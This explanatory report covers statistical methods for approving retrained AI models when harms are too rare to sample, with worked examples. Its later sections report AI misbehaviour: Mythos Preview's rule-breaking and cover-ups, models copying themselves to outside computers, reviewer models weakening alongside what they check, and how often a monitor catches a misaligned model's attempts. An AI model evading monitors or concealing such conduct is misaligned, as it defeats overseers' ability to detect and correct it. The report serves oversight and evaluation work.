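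The main experiments used requests for information about dangerous substances. From 900 requests, the researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the prompts instead of using only the riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

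To save computing time, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than the probability of any useful answer. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In that experiment, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The method assumes that future prompts will be of the same kind as the test prompts. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that the forecast is normally too high, but is too low when the test misses a rare kind of prompt that often causes failures. In the invented relationship-advice case, for example, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will probably include nobody who is planning to leave a violent partner. The other conversations may show no trend toward dangerous advice, so extrapolating from them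 would not predict the 80% failure rate in the missing situation.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that searches for risky prompts in stages. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, and generates more like them. If it keeps the top tenth each time, the prompts that remain after three stages represent the worst 1 in 1,000. This takes as few as 200 answers and requires no access to a model's internals, so the researchers could use it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But every answer needs a severity score, because the method uses the scores to choose which prompts to keep. The researchers measured excessive length and repetition, which a program can easily score. They built their prompts from random numbers, and they warn that the resulting rates do not show how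 often the behavior occurs in real use.

### Extrapolating back from amplified failures

Amplification produces many failures but doesn't reveal their true rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, published by Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz in October 2026, presents a method that estimates the true rate from how quickly failures become more common as amplification increases. They designed it for failures that safety training has made rare.

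In one of their examples, a developer trains Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to compare secret passwords in a way that doesn't leak information through the time it takes. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison instead. In 2,000 outputs, there is usually no failure either before or after the training, so a tester can't tell whether it helped. ALE works in three steps:

1. **Amplify.** The training made the failure rarer, so ALE applies the change in reverse and continues past the original model. On its scale, the trained model is at α = −1 and the original at α = 0. Failures become common at higher values.
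2. **Locate.** ALE generates outputs at a range of strengths and measures how far their token probabilities have moved from the original model's. Nobody has to judge these outputs. The measurements show roughly where the failure rate is still rising steadily, before nearly every output fails and the rate levels off.
3. **Estimate.** A judge labels about 1,000 outputs at that strength. The share that fail gives the failure rate there, and the token probabilities of the failures give the trend.

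In the last step, the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs. Its percentage growth is therefore the average percentage growth of those probabilities, and ALE can calculate this for each failure in the batch. If the failure rate is $P_*$ at the chosen strength α\*, and its logarithm rises with slope s, the estimate at any other strength β is

$$\hat P(\beta) = P_*\, e^{(\beta - \alpha^*)\,s}$$

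In the password example, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12%) failed at α\* = 4.5, which is 5.5 steps above the trained model. If each step down divided the failure rate by five, the trained model would fail about once in 58,000 outputs; if each step divided it by four, about once in 17,000. The effect of a small error in the slope, or of any bend in the line, grows with the length of the extrapolation.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The method worked down to rates of about 1 in 100,000, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of outputs. It mainly reduces the number of outputs that need to be judged. For the short expressions, ALE generated about 3,600 outputs per case, and a judge had to label about 1,000 of them.

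An earlier method, from Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, labels outputs at several strengths and fits a line through the results. With the same number of labels, this method was typically off by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.35 for ALE.

In one task that required a whole function rather than a single expression, ALE's estimate was eight times too low, so the four larger errors were not all on the safe side. Importance sampling did much worse on some of these tasks. For one of them, the amplified model produced none of the failing programs that direct sampling had found, and the importance-sampling estimate was 77 times too low, while ALE's was 1.3 times too high. This is the same problem as with A and B, and it affects ALE less because ALE uses the failures to measure a trend instead of adding up their weights.

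The accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on the choice of strength. When the researchers labeled outputs one step above the strength ALE had chosen, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three. The comparison also covered only cases in which direct sampling had found at least five failures, so it provides little evidence about accuracy at rates too low to confirm by direct sampling.

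Failure was hard to define even in these tests. In two of the rarest cases, every failure found by direct sampling came from a program that used the safe function but mishandled the error when it received a malicious file. The automated test counted these as security failures, although they did not show the unsafe behavior that the training was meant to remove. If a program's security is this hard to judge automatically, advice to a frightened person will be much harder to judge.

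### What each method requires

| Method | What it provides | What the tester must supply | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Examples of possible new behaviors | Suitable prompts and someone to read the answers | Token scores from both versions |
| Diff Mining | Words linked to the change | Varied ordinary text | Token scores from both versions |
| Anthropic's "diff" tool | Features found in only one model | Time to test thousands of features | Internals of both models |
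| Comparison of outputs | Descriptions of visible differences | Prompts that bring out the difference | Outputs only |
| Importance sampling with steering | Harm rate for a given prompt | A defined failure, a reliable judge and unsafe examples | Internals |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Highest risk among many more prompts | A defined failure and prompts typical of future use | Token probabilities, or many outputs per prompt |
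| RareTrap | Harm rate for generated prompts | A graded severity score | Outputs only |
| ALE | Harm rate for a given prompt | A defined failure and a reliable judge | Token probabilities from both versions |

A developer has all this access to its own models, while an outside evaluator usually has only the outputs. But the estimators that work on a single prompt don't measure how often users will be in the situation the prompt describes, so the developer still has to find that out.

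### Would ALE work for harms that retraining introduces?

All 41 of ALE's estimates concern failures that training had suppressed. Approvers are often more worried that retraining has made a harm more common. The mathematics also works for this case, because the developer can amplify the change forward, as Goodfire does, and extrapolate back to the candidate model.

Reichherzer and colleagues provide some evidence that the first two steps would carry over. They took three versions of the model trained toward a failure and three trained away from it, and amplified each in whichever direction made the failure more common. The failure rates of all six followed roughly the same curve against distance from the original model as they rose about ten-thousandfold. The versions trained toward the failure also needed less amplification, which suggests it is easier to break a model than to fix one.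 The candidate would be closer to the amplified failures than the reference model is, so its estimate would involve a shorter extrapolation.

But these versions learned little besides the failure. A real revision changes many things at once, and amplification exaggerates them all. If the harm is a tiny part of the change, the model's text may become incoherent before the harm is common enough to measure. Goodfire's medical experiment is encouraging because the harm emerged clearly even though only 5% of the training data was bad.

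Developers also know which failures they tried to suppress, but not which ones they introduced by accident. To aim tests at an accidental failure, they would first have to discover the harm, write a definition that a judge can apply, and find prompts that bring it out. In the relationship-advice case, a developer who had done this would no longer need ALE, because a few dozen ordinary answers would be enough.

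ALE would be more useful for a harm that is rare even on the right prompt. A good test would be Goodfire's model, which gave a harmful answer to the marriage question once in 10,000 attempts. About 300,000 direct samples would contain roughly 30 harmful answers, enough to check whether ALE can get close to the true rate from 1,000 samples.

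## What happens when approvals repeat over many rounds?

A developer who retrains a model every week decides whether to approve a new version about 50 times a year, and each decision is another chance to approve a bad model by mistake. Suppose all 50 candidate models have harm rates exactly at the tolerable rate, and each check independently has a 5% chance of passing a model that bad. The chance that all 50 models are rejected is $0.95^{50}$, or 8%. The developer therefore has a 92% chance of approving at least one bad model, and would approve 2.5 on average.

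Most candidates may cause harm less often than the tolerable rate. If only five of the 50 are at that rate, the chance of approving at least one of those five is 23%. But when a developer rejects a model, retrains it and tests it again, a fault that survives retraining has another 5% chance of passing.

### Sharing an error budget across rounds

The developer can instead set one limit for the whole series, called an error budget, and divide it among the rounds. To keep the total risk to 5% over 50 rounds, the developer could allow each check at most a 0.1% chance of false acceptance. This works even if the checks aren't independent, because the chance of at least one false acceptance can't exceed the sum of the chances for each check.

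Under a zero-failure plan, lowering the risk of approving a model that causes harm at rate p from 5% to 0.1% per round raises the number of clean outputs needed from 3/p to 6.9/p. Each sample is 2.3 times as large, so 50 rounds require about 115 times as much reading as one ordinary check. If the tolerable rate p is 1 in 1,000 and each output takes five minutes to read, that is about 14 years of full-time work for one reviewer. Larger samples also reject more good models. A model with one-tenth of the tolerable rate fails the check half the time, up from 26%.

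Developers often don't know how many rounds there will be. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give a schedule that works for any number. If δ is the total budget, round k gets

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

With a budget of 5%, round 1 gets 2.5%, round 2 gets 0.83% and round 50 gets 0.002%, and the sum never exceeds 5%. The required sample grows slowly, from 3.7/p in round 1 to 7.7/p in round 10 and 10.8/p in round 50. Over 50 rounds, a developer would read as many samples as in about 150 ordinary checks, compared with 115 if the developer knew the number of rounds in advance.

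If the samples can't grow, the tests eventually become too strict to approve even good changes. Statisticians call this alpha-death. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) avoids it by budgeting for a moving window, such as the last 15 rounds. As older rounds drop out, they free up their share of the budget. The limit then applies to each window, not to the software's whole history.

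### A drift too slow to see between versions

An error budget limits the chance of approving one bad version. A harm can also grow a little in each round, so no single revision looks worse than the one before.

Suppose a model starts with no harmful outputs, and each round of retraining adds one harmful output per million. In each round, the developer checks 100,000 new outputs, mostly with an automated reviewer, and recognizes every harmful one in that sample.

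| Round | Harmful outputs per million | Chance of finding one in this round | Chance of having found one by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 18% | 26% |
| 4 | 4 | 33% | 63% |
| 6 | 6 | 45% | 88% |
| 8 | 8 | 55% | 97% |

Each check is weak, but together they will probably reveal the harm within eight rounds. This requires fresh prompts in each round, because a developer who reuses a set that lacks the dangerous situation will miss the harm every time.

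A developer who only compares each version with the previous one will probably miss the drift. By the two-version formula, detecting the step from 10 to 11 harmful outputs per million takes about 170 million outputs from each version. Comparing the version from round 20 with the one from round 10 takes only 2.3 million from each, because the harm rate has doubled. Each round adds the same small increase, so the gap between the newest version and a fixed early one keeps growing. Developers should therefore keep an early version and regularly test new versions against it.

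On average, the developer in this example approves three versions before finding the first harmful output. If that output doesn't appear until round eight, the developer has already approved seven harmful versions. If each of those versions handled ten million conversations, together they produced about 280 harmful ones. Going back to version seven would reduce the harm rate by only an eighth, so the developer would have to retest the earlier versions to decide how far back to go.

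Feng and colleagues studied the same problem in medical software that updates itself. In drug trials, a new treatment sometimes only has to be "not much worse" than the current one. If each new treatment is compared with the last, small losses can add up, which researchers call bio-creep. Feng and colleagues simulated a diagnostic program with two measures of accuracy, both starting at about 79%. An update could pass if it was better on one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other. The simulated manufacturer proposed updates that gained a little on one measure and lost twice as much on the other, switching which measure improved each time.

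When the approval rule compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures fell to about 72% over 200 rounds. When it compared each update with every version approved so far, they stayed at 78%. Comparing with the original alone worked equally well here but failed in another simulation, where the program started at 70%, improved, and then repeatedly got worse and better. After the initial improvement, almost any version could beat the original, so the rule approved 43 versions and ended at 75%. The rule that used every approved version ended at 80%. That rule was slower to approve updates when every one was a large improvement.

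American law uses a fixed reference in a related case. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, can approve a manufacturer's planned changes to a device in advance. If someone later seeks clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to that one, the FDA requires a comparison with the version it authorized before the planned changes. RAPS (2024), a professional body for regulatory staff, reported that the agency's final guidance keeps this rule.

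Real drift may not be slow or steady. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that stored their experience of harmless tasks and used it in later ones. The success rate of attacks on the agents, measured every 20 steps, rose sharply at first, then leveled off, and did not return to its starting level for any model. After the early rise, neighboring versions would have looked about equally safe, and only a comparison with the original would have shown the full loss of safety.

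Any comparison over time also assumes that test conditions stay the same. According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), the usual methods for limiting errors over many tests work only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Chatbot users change what they ask, so the developer should run the old and new versions on the same current prompts instead of relying on the old version's past results.

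### Stopping a check early

With so many checks to run, a developer will want to end each one as soon as the answer is clear. Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s to do this in industrial quality control. After testing each item, the inspector calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be if the batch were bad than if it were good, and stops when this ratio is high enough to reject the batch or low enough to accept it.

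Suppose a bad model has a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a good one has a rate of 1 in 10,000, and the developer accepts a 5% risk of each kind of mistake. The developer tracks the ratio of the probability of the observed outputs under the bad model to their probability under the good one. This ratio starts at 1. A harmful output is ten times as probable from the bad model, so it multiplies the ratio by 10. A clean output is slightly less probable from the bad model, so it multiplies the ratio by about 0.9991. The developer rejects the model if the ratio reaches 19 and approves it if the ratio falls to 1/19.

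The sequential test ends in approval after about 3,270 clean outputs in a row. A single harmful output raises the number of clean outputs needed by about 2,560, and two harmful outputs among the first 1,840 lead to rejection. A fixed-size sample would need about 6,300 outputs for the same risks, while the sequential test needs an average of about 4,100 if the model is good and 2,500 if it is bad.

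Early stopping is safe only when the approval rule accounts for it. Suppose a developer who finds a harmful output discards the sample and draws another, repeating this until a sample comes back clean. An ordinary 5% check passes a model at the tolerable rate of harm 5% of the time, so such a model has a 40% chance of passing within ten tries and will pass eventually.

Some tests remain valid no matter how often the developer looks at the results or when the developer stops. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) explains them as a betting game. The tester starts with $1 and bets against a claim, on terms that would be fair if the claim were true. Ville's inequality shows that, if the claim is true, the tester has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The tester can therefore reject the claim whenever the total reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting it.

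To apply this to a harm rate, suppose a tester bets against the claim that at least a share p of outputs is harmful. A tester who stakes everything on each output being clean multiplies the money by 1/(1 − p) with every clean output and loses it all on the first harmful one. The money reaches $20 after about 3/p clean outputs, the same number the rule of three gives. Smaller stakes would let the test continue after a harmful output but would require a longer clean run. No valid test at 95% confidence can approve a model after a shorter clean run than the rule of three requires, because a model with harm rate p would produce that run more than 5% of the time. Early stopping therefore saves time mainly on models that fail.

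### Less checking after a good record

Factories also save work by not inspecting some lots at all. Harold Dodge, who had helped invent acceptance sampling, introduced this practice in 1955, according to *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990). In the common version, the buyer inspects every lot until a set number in a row have passed, then inspects only a random fraction of them. After one failure, the buyer goes back to inspecting every lot.

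Boarnet and Powell (2025), in *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling*, simulated repeated inspections of US Army ammunition. After six good lots, their simulated buyer inspected only one lot in ten.

| Quality of the lots | Reduction in testing | Bad lots accepted when testing every lot | Bad lots accepted when skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and good | 87% | No bad lots | No bad lots |
| Gradual trend with some variation | 37% | 16% | 20% |
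| Erratic, with no trend | 70% | 30% | 80% |

Skipping tests works when recent lots predict the next one. Boarnet and Powell also tried estimating current quality from past tests, giving recent results more weight. This did no better on the erratic lots, because there was no pattern to learn. They advise against any form of skipping if accepting more bad lots could seriously harm the product's users.

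A good record of AI updates is evidence about the next update if the same process produced all of them. If a developer updates a model every month with new examples from the same source, the same training method and the same reviewers, ten good updates are some reason to expect an eleventh. The record no longer supports that expectation when the developer changes the process, for example by starting from a different model, using a new source of data or adding a new reward. Good results from earlier GPT-4o updates gave OpenAI no evidence that adding a reward based on users' ratings might make the model more sycophantic.

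A record of clean checks can't rule out harms too rare for the checks to detect. If ten candidates in a row each produced 3,000 clean outputs, their average harm rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. But this average is weak evidence about any one new version, which could be ten times as bad. For a severe harm, a good record might justify checking routine updates less often, but not skipping the check after a change in training.

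### Statistical gates for systems that revise themselves

Some AI agents now revise themselves over many rounds without human involvement, usually by changing the prompts, tools and memory around a fixed language model. A program called a gate decides which revisions to keep, usually by accepting any that score higher on a small test set reused in every round. ZayxShawn tried such a gate on small models when no real improvement was available. It still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and later testing showed that 72% to 100% of these were not improvements. A gate based on the betting test accepted almost none, but it limits the risk only for each candidate, not for the whole run.

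Wu and colleagues' gate, the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), does limit the risk for the whole run. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, but SGM requires a statistical test instead of a proof. With a budget of 5%, the chance that it will ever accept a change that does not improve the average score is at most 5%, however many changes the system tries.

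The guarantee holds only if the system settles on a candidate before drawing the test sample, so that it can't tailor the candidate to the test. The system must also count every attempt, including failed and interrupted ones, against the error budget. The candidate must be unable to alter the scoring program, the test data or the record of the budget. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proposes another condition, a cap on how flexible the system may become. Otherwise, the system could grow complex enough to fit its limited data without learning anything general.

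In SGM's main experiment, a program chose settings for a numerical calculation in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. With only a quick screening test, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one harmful change. With SGM, none did, but SGM needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. A simpler gate that allowed a 5% risk of error in every round also accepted no harmful changes, and used slightly fewer comparisons than SGM.

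In synthetic tests, SGM reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented involved changes that had no effect. It also missed more real improvements than the simpler gate. An ordinary 5% test had a 29% chance of accepting one small improvement, while SGM's tenth test had less than a 5% chance. Wu and colleagues also tried SGM on an image classifier, where it accepted one revision, which raised accuracy from 65% to 77%, and rejected the next. This trial shows that the procedure can run on a real model, but two decisions are far too few to measure how often it makes mistakes.

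SGM can also be too strict to be useful. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared several gates over 30 rounds of question-answering and programming tasks. One version of SGM accepted nothing, and another accepted three updates across all runs. The paper's own gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably bad, rather than the chance of accepting even one, so it can relax its tests as good updates accumulate. On average, 46% of the updates that the usual gate accepted were no better than what they replaced, compared with 2.8% for TRUST, which also reached the highest average score.

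Neither guarantee is suitable for severe harms. In these experiments, TRUST's limit allowed up to 30% of accepted updates to be bad, and an update counted as bad only if it lowered the average score by at least ten percentage points. Smaller losses could still add up, as in bio-creep. SGM's limit is stricter, but Wu and colleagues say that it does not bound catastrophic losses in rare cases.

Both gates test an average, which can hide rare harms. In the invented relationship-advice case, the one harmful conversation in 50,000 would lower the average score by at most 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a tiny improvement in the other answers would outweigh it. A developer could add a separate gate for the harm rate, but that gate would need at least 3/p clean outputs in every round.

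People who read revisions one at a time can also miss harms. One update might let an agent read customers' files, and a later one might let it send emails without asking. Each could be reasonable alone, but together they would let the agent leak private data. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) recommends tracking each lasting change an accepted update makes, because a reviewer who treats an update as a single unit may lose sight of the parts that matter later.

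### When the revised model judges the next revision

All these calculations assume that the reviewer stays equally good. But if a developer uses each newly approved model to review the next candidate, a fault that makes the model more harmful could also make it worse at recognizing that harm.

Suppose the reviewer in the drift example starts by recognizing 80% of harmful outputs. If its sensitivity stays at 80%, the checks have a 94% chance of finding at least one harmful output by round eight. If its sensitivity falls by a fifth each round, to 64%, then 51% and so on, that chance is 68%. More rounds then no longer guarantee that the developer will find the problem, because the reviewer gets worse faster than the harm rate rises. Even if the rounds went on forever, there would be a 14% chance that the reviewer never flagged a harmful output.

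Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, considers agents that produce their own training data, components and evaluators. Most mathematical guarantees about learning assume that these come from outside the agent. Sengupta notes that when this assumption fails, the guarantee is unproven but may still hold. Sengupta's system passes its revisions through a gate based on SGM, but whether the guarantees hold for the whole loop is still an open question.

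*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) describes an experiment in which each version of a model taught the next. The experiment started with two open models that responded safely to 20 harmful requests. In each round, the model answered a request with a harmless cue added, such as the word "Excellent", and was then trained to give the same answer without the cue. The retrained model became the teacher for the next round. Although the first answers were all safe, the models' compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3.

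Their performance on math and instruction-following tests did not decline, so an approver who relied on those tests would have missed the change. Testing with a few dozen harmful requests would have exposed it. The effect appeared after training on harmless prompts that the researchers had selected to produce it, but not after training on randomly generated harmless prompts.

A developer can use a model's judgment without letting the model decide what passes. Sengupta's agent writes its own tests to guide its search for a software fix, but separate tests kept out of that search measure the result. In TRUST, a language model reviews each candidate before the test and suggests how much of the error budget to use on it. Poor suggestions may cause the gate to fail to approve good updates, but the limit on approving bad ones still holds.

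Keeping the same reviewer forever has problems too. Candidates trained against it may learn to satisfy it without becoming safer, and newer models may behave in ways it was never tested on. Wu and colleagues therefore allow the reviewer to change, but only with a separate justification. A developer could treat a new reviewer as a candidate that needs its own approval, and have the old and new reviewers judge the same transcripts, with people supplying the correct answers. If the old reviewer catches 90 of 100 harmful transcripts and the new one catches 70, the developer should keep the old one until it finds out why the new one catches fewer.

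## What approval rule suits a harm too rare to sample?

An approver who can't rule out a rare harm by sampling must still accept or reject the candidate model. One way to decide is to estimate the expected loss, which is the harm rate p times the number of uses N times the loss per event L:

$$\text{expected loss} = p\,N\,L$$

Suppose a developer has checked three million conversations, found no harm, and expects the model to have a billion more. At 95% confidence, the harm rate could still be as high as one in a million, which would mean 1,000 harmful conversations. If each costs $50 million, roughly the value US agencies would place on preventing four deaths, the expected loss could be as high as $50 billion.

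That is an upper limit rather than a forecast. An approver who initially considered every harm rate equally likely would now expect a rate of about one in three million, or 333 events. An approver with good evidence from other sources might expect far fewer.

The approver must weigh this loss against the candidate's advantages over the reference model. If the candidate adds one harmful conversation in a million, it must be worth $50 more per conversation to break even. An improvement worth one cent per conversation would justify an added harm rate of at most one in five billion, and confirming that rate would take 15 billion conversations without a harm.

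### Inspect everything or nothing

In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave manufacturers a rule for minimizing the combined cost of inspections and missed failures. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one item and k₂ the loss from one missed failure. If the inspector checks a share f of the items, the average cost per item is

$$f k_1 + (1-f)\,p\,k_2$$

This is a straight line in f, so the lowest cost is always at one end. The manufacturer should inspect every item if p is above k₁/k₂ and none if p is below it.

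If reading a conversation costs $5 and a missed harm costs $50 million, the threshold for reading every conversation is one harm in 10 million. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain 100 harms costing $5 billion, the same as the cost of reading them all. At one in a million, reading them all would save $45 billion. At one in 100 million, reading them all would cost ten times as much as the harm it prevented.

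Three million clean conversations are too few to determine whether the model's rate of harm is above or below the threshold. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 million would take 30 million clean conversations and cost $150 million.

Deming's rule assumes a stable failure rate, but retraining can change the rate abruptly. It also assumes that every failure costs about the same and that inspectors recognize every failure they see. If they recognize only 70%, full inspection is worthwhile only when the failure rate is above about one in 7 million.

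Most importantly, the inspector must be able to stop a bad item before it does damage. No one can inspect the model's future outputs before sign-off, because they don't exist yet. Reading a billion conversations after release, at five minutes each, would take people about 42,000 working years, and users would not wait five minutes for each reply.

An automated reviewer could check every reply before the user sees it. Suppose it costs one cent per conversation, flags 80% of harmful cases, and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If people check each alarm at a cost of $5, false alarms add half a cent per conversation. Screening every conversation is then worthwhile if harm occurs in more than about one in 2.7 billion. This supports the military's preference for automatic screening of critical defects, although a reviewer that classifies dangerous relationship advice as kind would prevent none of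 the loss.

### Do common harms deserve most of the reading?

Minimizing expected loss can also mean looking for frequent, moderate harms. Suppose one possible fault costs users $20 in one conversation out of 100, or $200 million over a billion conversations. Another costs $50 million in one conversation out of a million, or $50 billion over the same billion conversations. The two faults are equally likely to be present, and the developer will reject the model if it finds either.

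Reading 300 random conversations takes 25 hours. If the common fault is present, the reading has a 95% chance of revealing it, for an average saving of about $190 million. The rare fault would do 250 times as much damage, but the reading has only a 0.03% chance of revealing it if it is present, so the average saving is $15 million.

But the benefit of looking for common faults falls quickly. Reading another 300 random conversations would add about $9 million in expected savings from the common fault, because the developer would probably have found it in the first 300, and $15 million from the rare fault. If the developer could instead select conversations in which the rare fault is 100 times as common, reading 300 of those would be worth about $1.5 billion.

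Users also tend to notice common faults soon after release, and developers can often correct them. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update within three days. Users may not complain about a fault they enjoy, though, so developers should still read a random sample of responses. A few days of reading will catch most common faults, and after that the reviewers' time is better spent on situations where a mistake would be severe.

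### Alternatives to a larger sample

A developer can review every edit in a small critical class. Suppose 200 of 10,000 proposed edits would change the model's written principles, its permissions, or the instructions for its automated reviewer. Having two people spend two hours each on every edit in this class would take 800 hours in total, about the time needed to read all 10,000 for five minutes each. At $60 an hour, the review costs $240 per edit. If a bad edit would cause a single $50 million loss, the review is worthwhile when more than about one edit in 200,000 is bad.

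Anthropic did something similar before training Claude Mythos Preview. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company scored its training environments, the simulated tasks in which the model learns, on whether they might reward power-seeking. People then reviewed the highest-scoring environments and found nothing concerning. A broader check for faulty environments found many problems but missed some, which the model then trained on. Anthropic also warns that individually harmless training examples can be harmful together, as they were for OLMo 3, so the trained model still needs testing.

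Limiting what the model may do reduces the number of dangerous uses or the loss from each. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected customers and did not let it manage access controls. But the company used the model so widely in its own work that it could not rely on such limits to rule out any of the dangers it considered.

A developer can also send the riskiest requests to an older model. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When safety filters block a request about cybersecurity or biology, Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 answers instead. The filters also block some legitimate work, though Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with the previous version.

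In a staged release, the developer gives the candidate to a small share of users and returns to the reference model if problems appear. If someone recognizes and reports each harm with probability r, the developer receives the first report after an average of 1/r harms, regardless of the harm rate. For example, if one harm in 20 leads to a report, the first report arrives after an average of 20 harms.

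Releasing slowly does not reduce that number, but it limits the harm done while the developer investigates. In the invented relationship-advice case, where full use caused 200 harms a week, 400 more would occur during a two-week investigation. At 1% of the traffic, only four would occur, although the first report would take about ten weeks to arrive instead of less than a day.

Refusing approval avoids all the candidate's new harms, but users lose its benefits and remain exposed to the reference model's faults. Refusal makes sense when the possible loss is extreme and neither limits nor staged release would contain it. It is also expensive for a company with competitors. In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, Anthropic dropped a promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were under control. The critic Nathan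 Calvin faults the company for this in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

### What RotaShield shows about staged evidence

RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in young children. In trials before its approval, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 infants in the comparison groups developed intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. If the vaccine did not affect the risk of intussusception, at least five of the six cases would still fall in the vaccinated group 39% of the time.

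The FDA approved RotaShield in August 1998. The label listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisers recommended watching for it.

By early July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending the vaccine on July 16, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (Murphy et al., 2001) estimated that the vaccine caused one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. At a rate of one in 10,000, the original trials would have had one extra case on average and a 37% chance of having none.

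The makers of the next two vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, ran much larger trials, with about 68,000 and 63,000 infants. Roughly half the infants in each trial received the vaccine, which was slightly more than the 30,000 that the rule of three requires for a rate of one in 10,000. In the weeks after a dose, six infants who received RotaTeq developed intussusception, compared with five who received a placebo. For Rotarix, the counts were six and seven.

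Later monitoring found that these vaccines do cause intussusception, in roughly one to five of every 100,000 infants. Neither trial was large enough to detect this risk. Health authorities kept both in use because the vaccines prevent far more hospitalizations than they cause.

Withdrawing RotaShield also delayed protection against rotavirus, which around 2000 killed an estimated 440,000 young children a year, most of them in poor countries. RotaShield might have saved many lives there despite its side effect, but after its withdrawal in the United States, other countries were unlikely to adopt it. The results of the two large trials did not appear until 2006. An approval rule based only on the harm a product causes would not account for those years of delay.

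### When withdrawal comes too late

Monitoring of RotaShield worked because infants with intussusception usually became ill within two weeks of a dose and needed emergency care. Doctors could recognize the condition and knew where to report it. In the relationship-advice case, the police might record a killing without anyone learning that the victim had consulted a chatbot. If nobody connects such deaths to the model, r is close to zero, and a staged release could continue indefinitely without a warning.

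Withdrawal also prevents only future harm. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, explains that the report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. For most reversible threats inside the company, Anthropic expects that a misaligned model would make repeated attempts, some of them where a monitor could detect them, that the monitor would catch at least one, and that staff would respond in time. The irreversible threats include a model copying itself to outside computers.

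The chance of catching a model depends heavily on how many attempts it makes. Suppose half of the attempts occur where a monitor can see them, and the monitor recognizes 30% of those. Each attempt then has a 15% chance of detection. A model that tries 20 times has a 96% chance of being caught at least once, but a model that needs only one successful attempt has an 85% chance of escaping notice.

For some dangers, the early stages of a release may be the riskiest. Anthropic normally uses new models internally before giving them to customers, and an internal model can have access to research code, training systems and safety tools that customers never see. In the August report, the company considers catastrophic harm more likely from internal use than from outside use.

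A value shift can also outlast the model that introduced it. Anthropic has used Mythos Preview for data generation, model training and safeguards. If such a model has a harmful shift, successors trained on its data may acquire the shift, and monitors it helped build may fail to detect it. Going back to the reference model would not fix those successors or monitors. RotaShield had no comparable influence on later vaccines.

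A developer could reduce this danger by recording which version produced each piece of training data and safety code. It could also keep a new version's work out of later models until that version has a longer track record. This would slow development, and a shift that appeared only rarely might still get through.

### How developers justify approval

Anthropic argues that the combined risk from its models is low enough to accept, but does not claim to have ruled out rare severe behavior. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the danger of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". It concludes that Anthropic's AI development and deployment pass "a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial work. That benefit comes largely from Anthropic's place in the industry rather than from any one model, so the same argument could support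 approving many different candidates.

In April, Anthropic separately assessed the chance that Mythos Preview would attempt a seriously harmful action and the chance that the attempt would succeed. Despite the model's rule-breaking and cover-ups, Anthropic thought it unlikely that the model had consistent dangerous goals, partly because earlier models had shown no sign of them after release. It gave this evidence less weight than before because Mythos Preview was much more capable than those models. Its overall rating was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

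The August report breaks the expected harm down further, by whether a kind of misalignment is known or unknown and whether it would appear widely or only in certain situations. Anthropic then assesses how likely each kind is, how much harm it could do, and whether the company would stop it. Much of the argument depends on the claim that current models probably can't hide misaligned behavior from Anthropic's checks. If that is true, the absence of a warning is evidence of safety.

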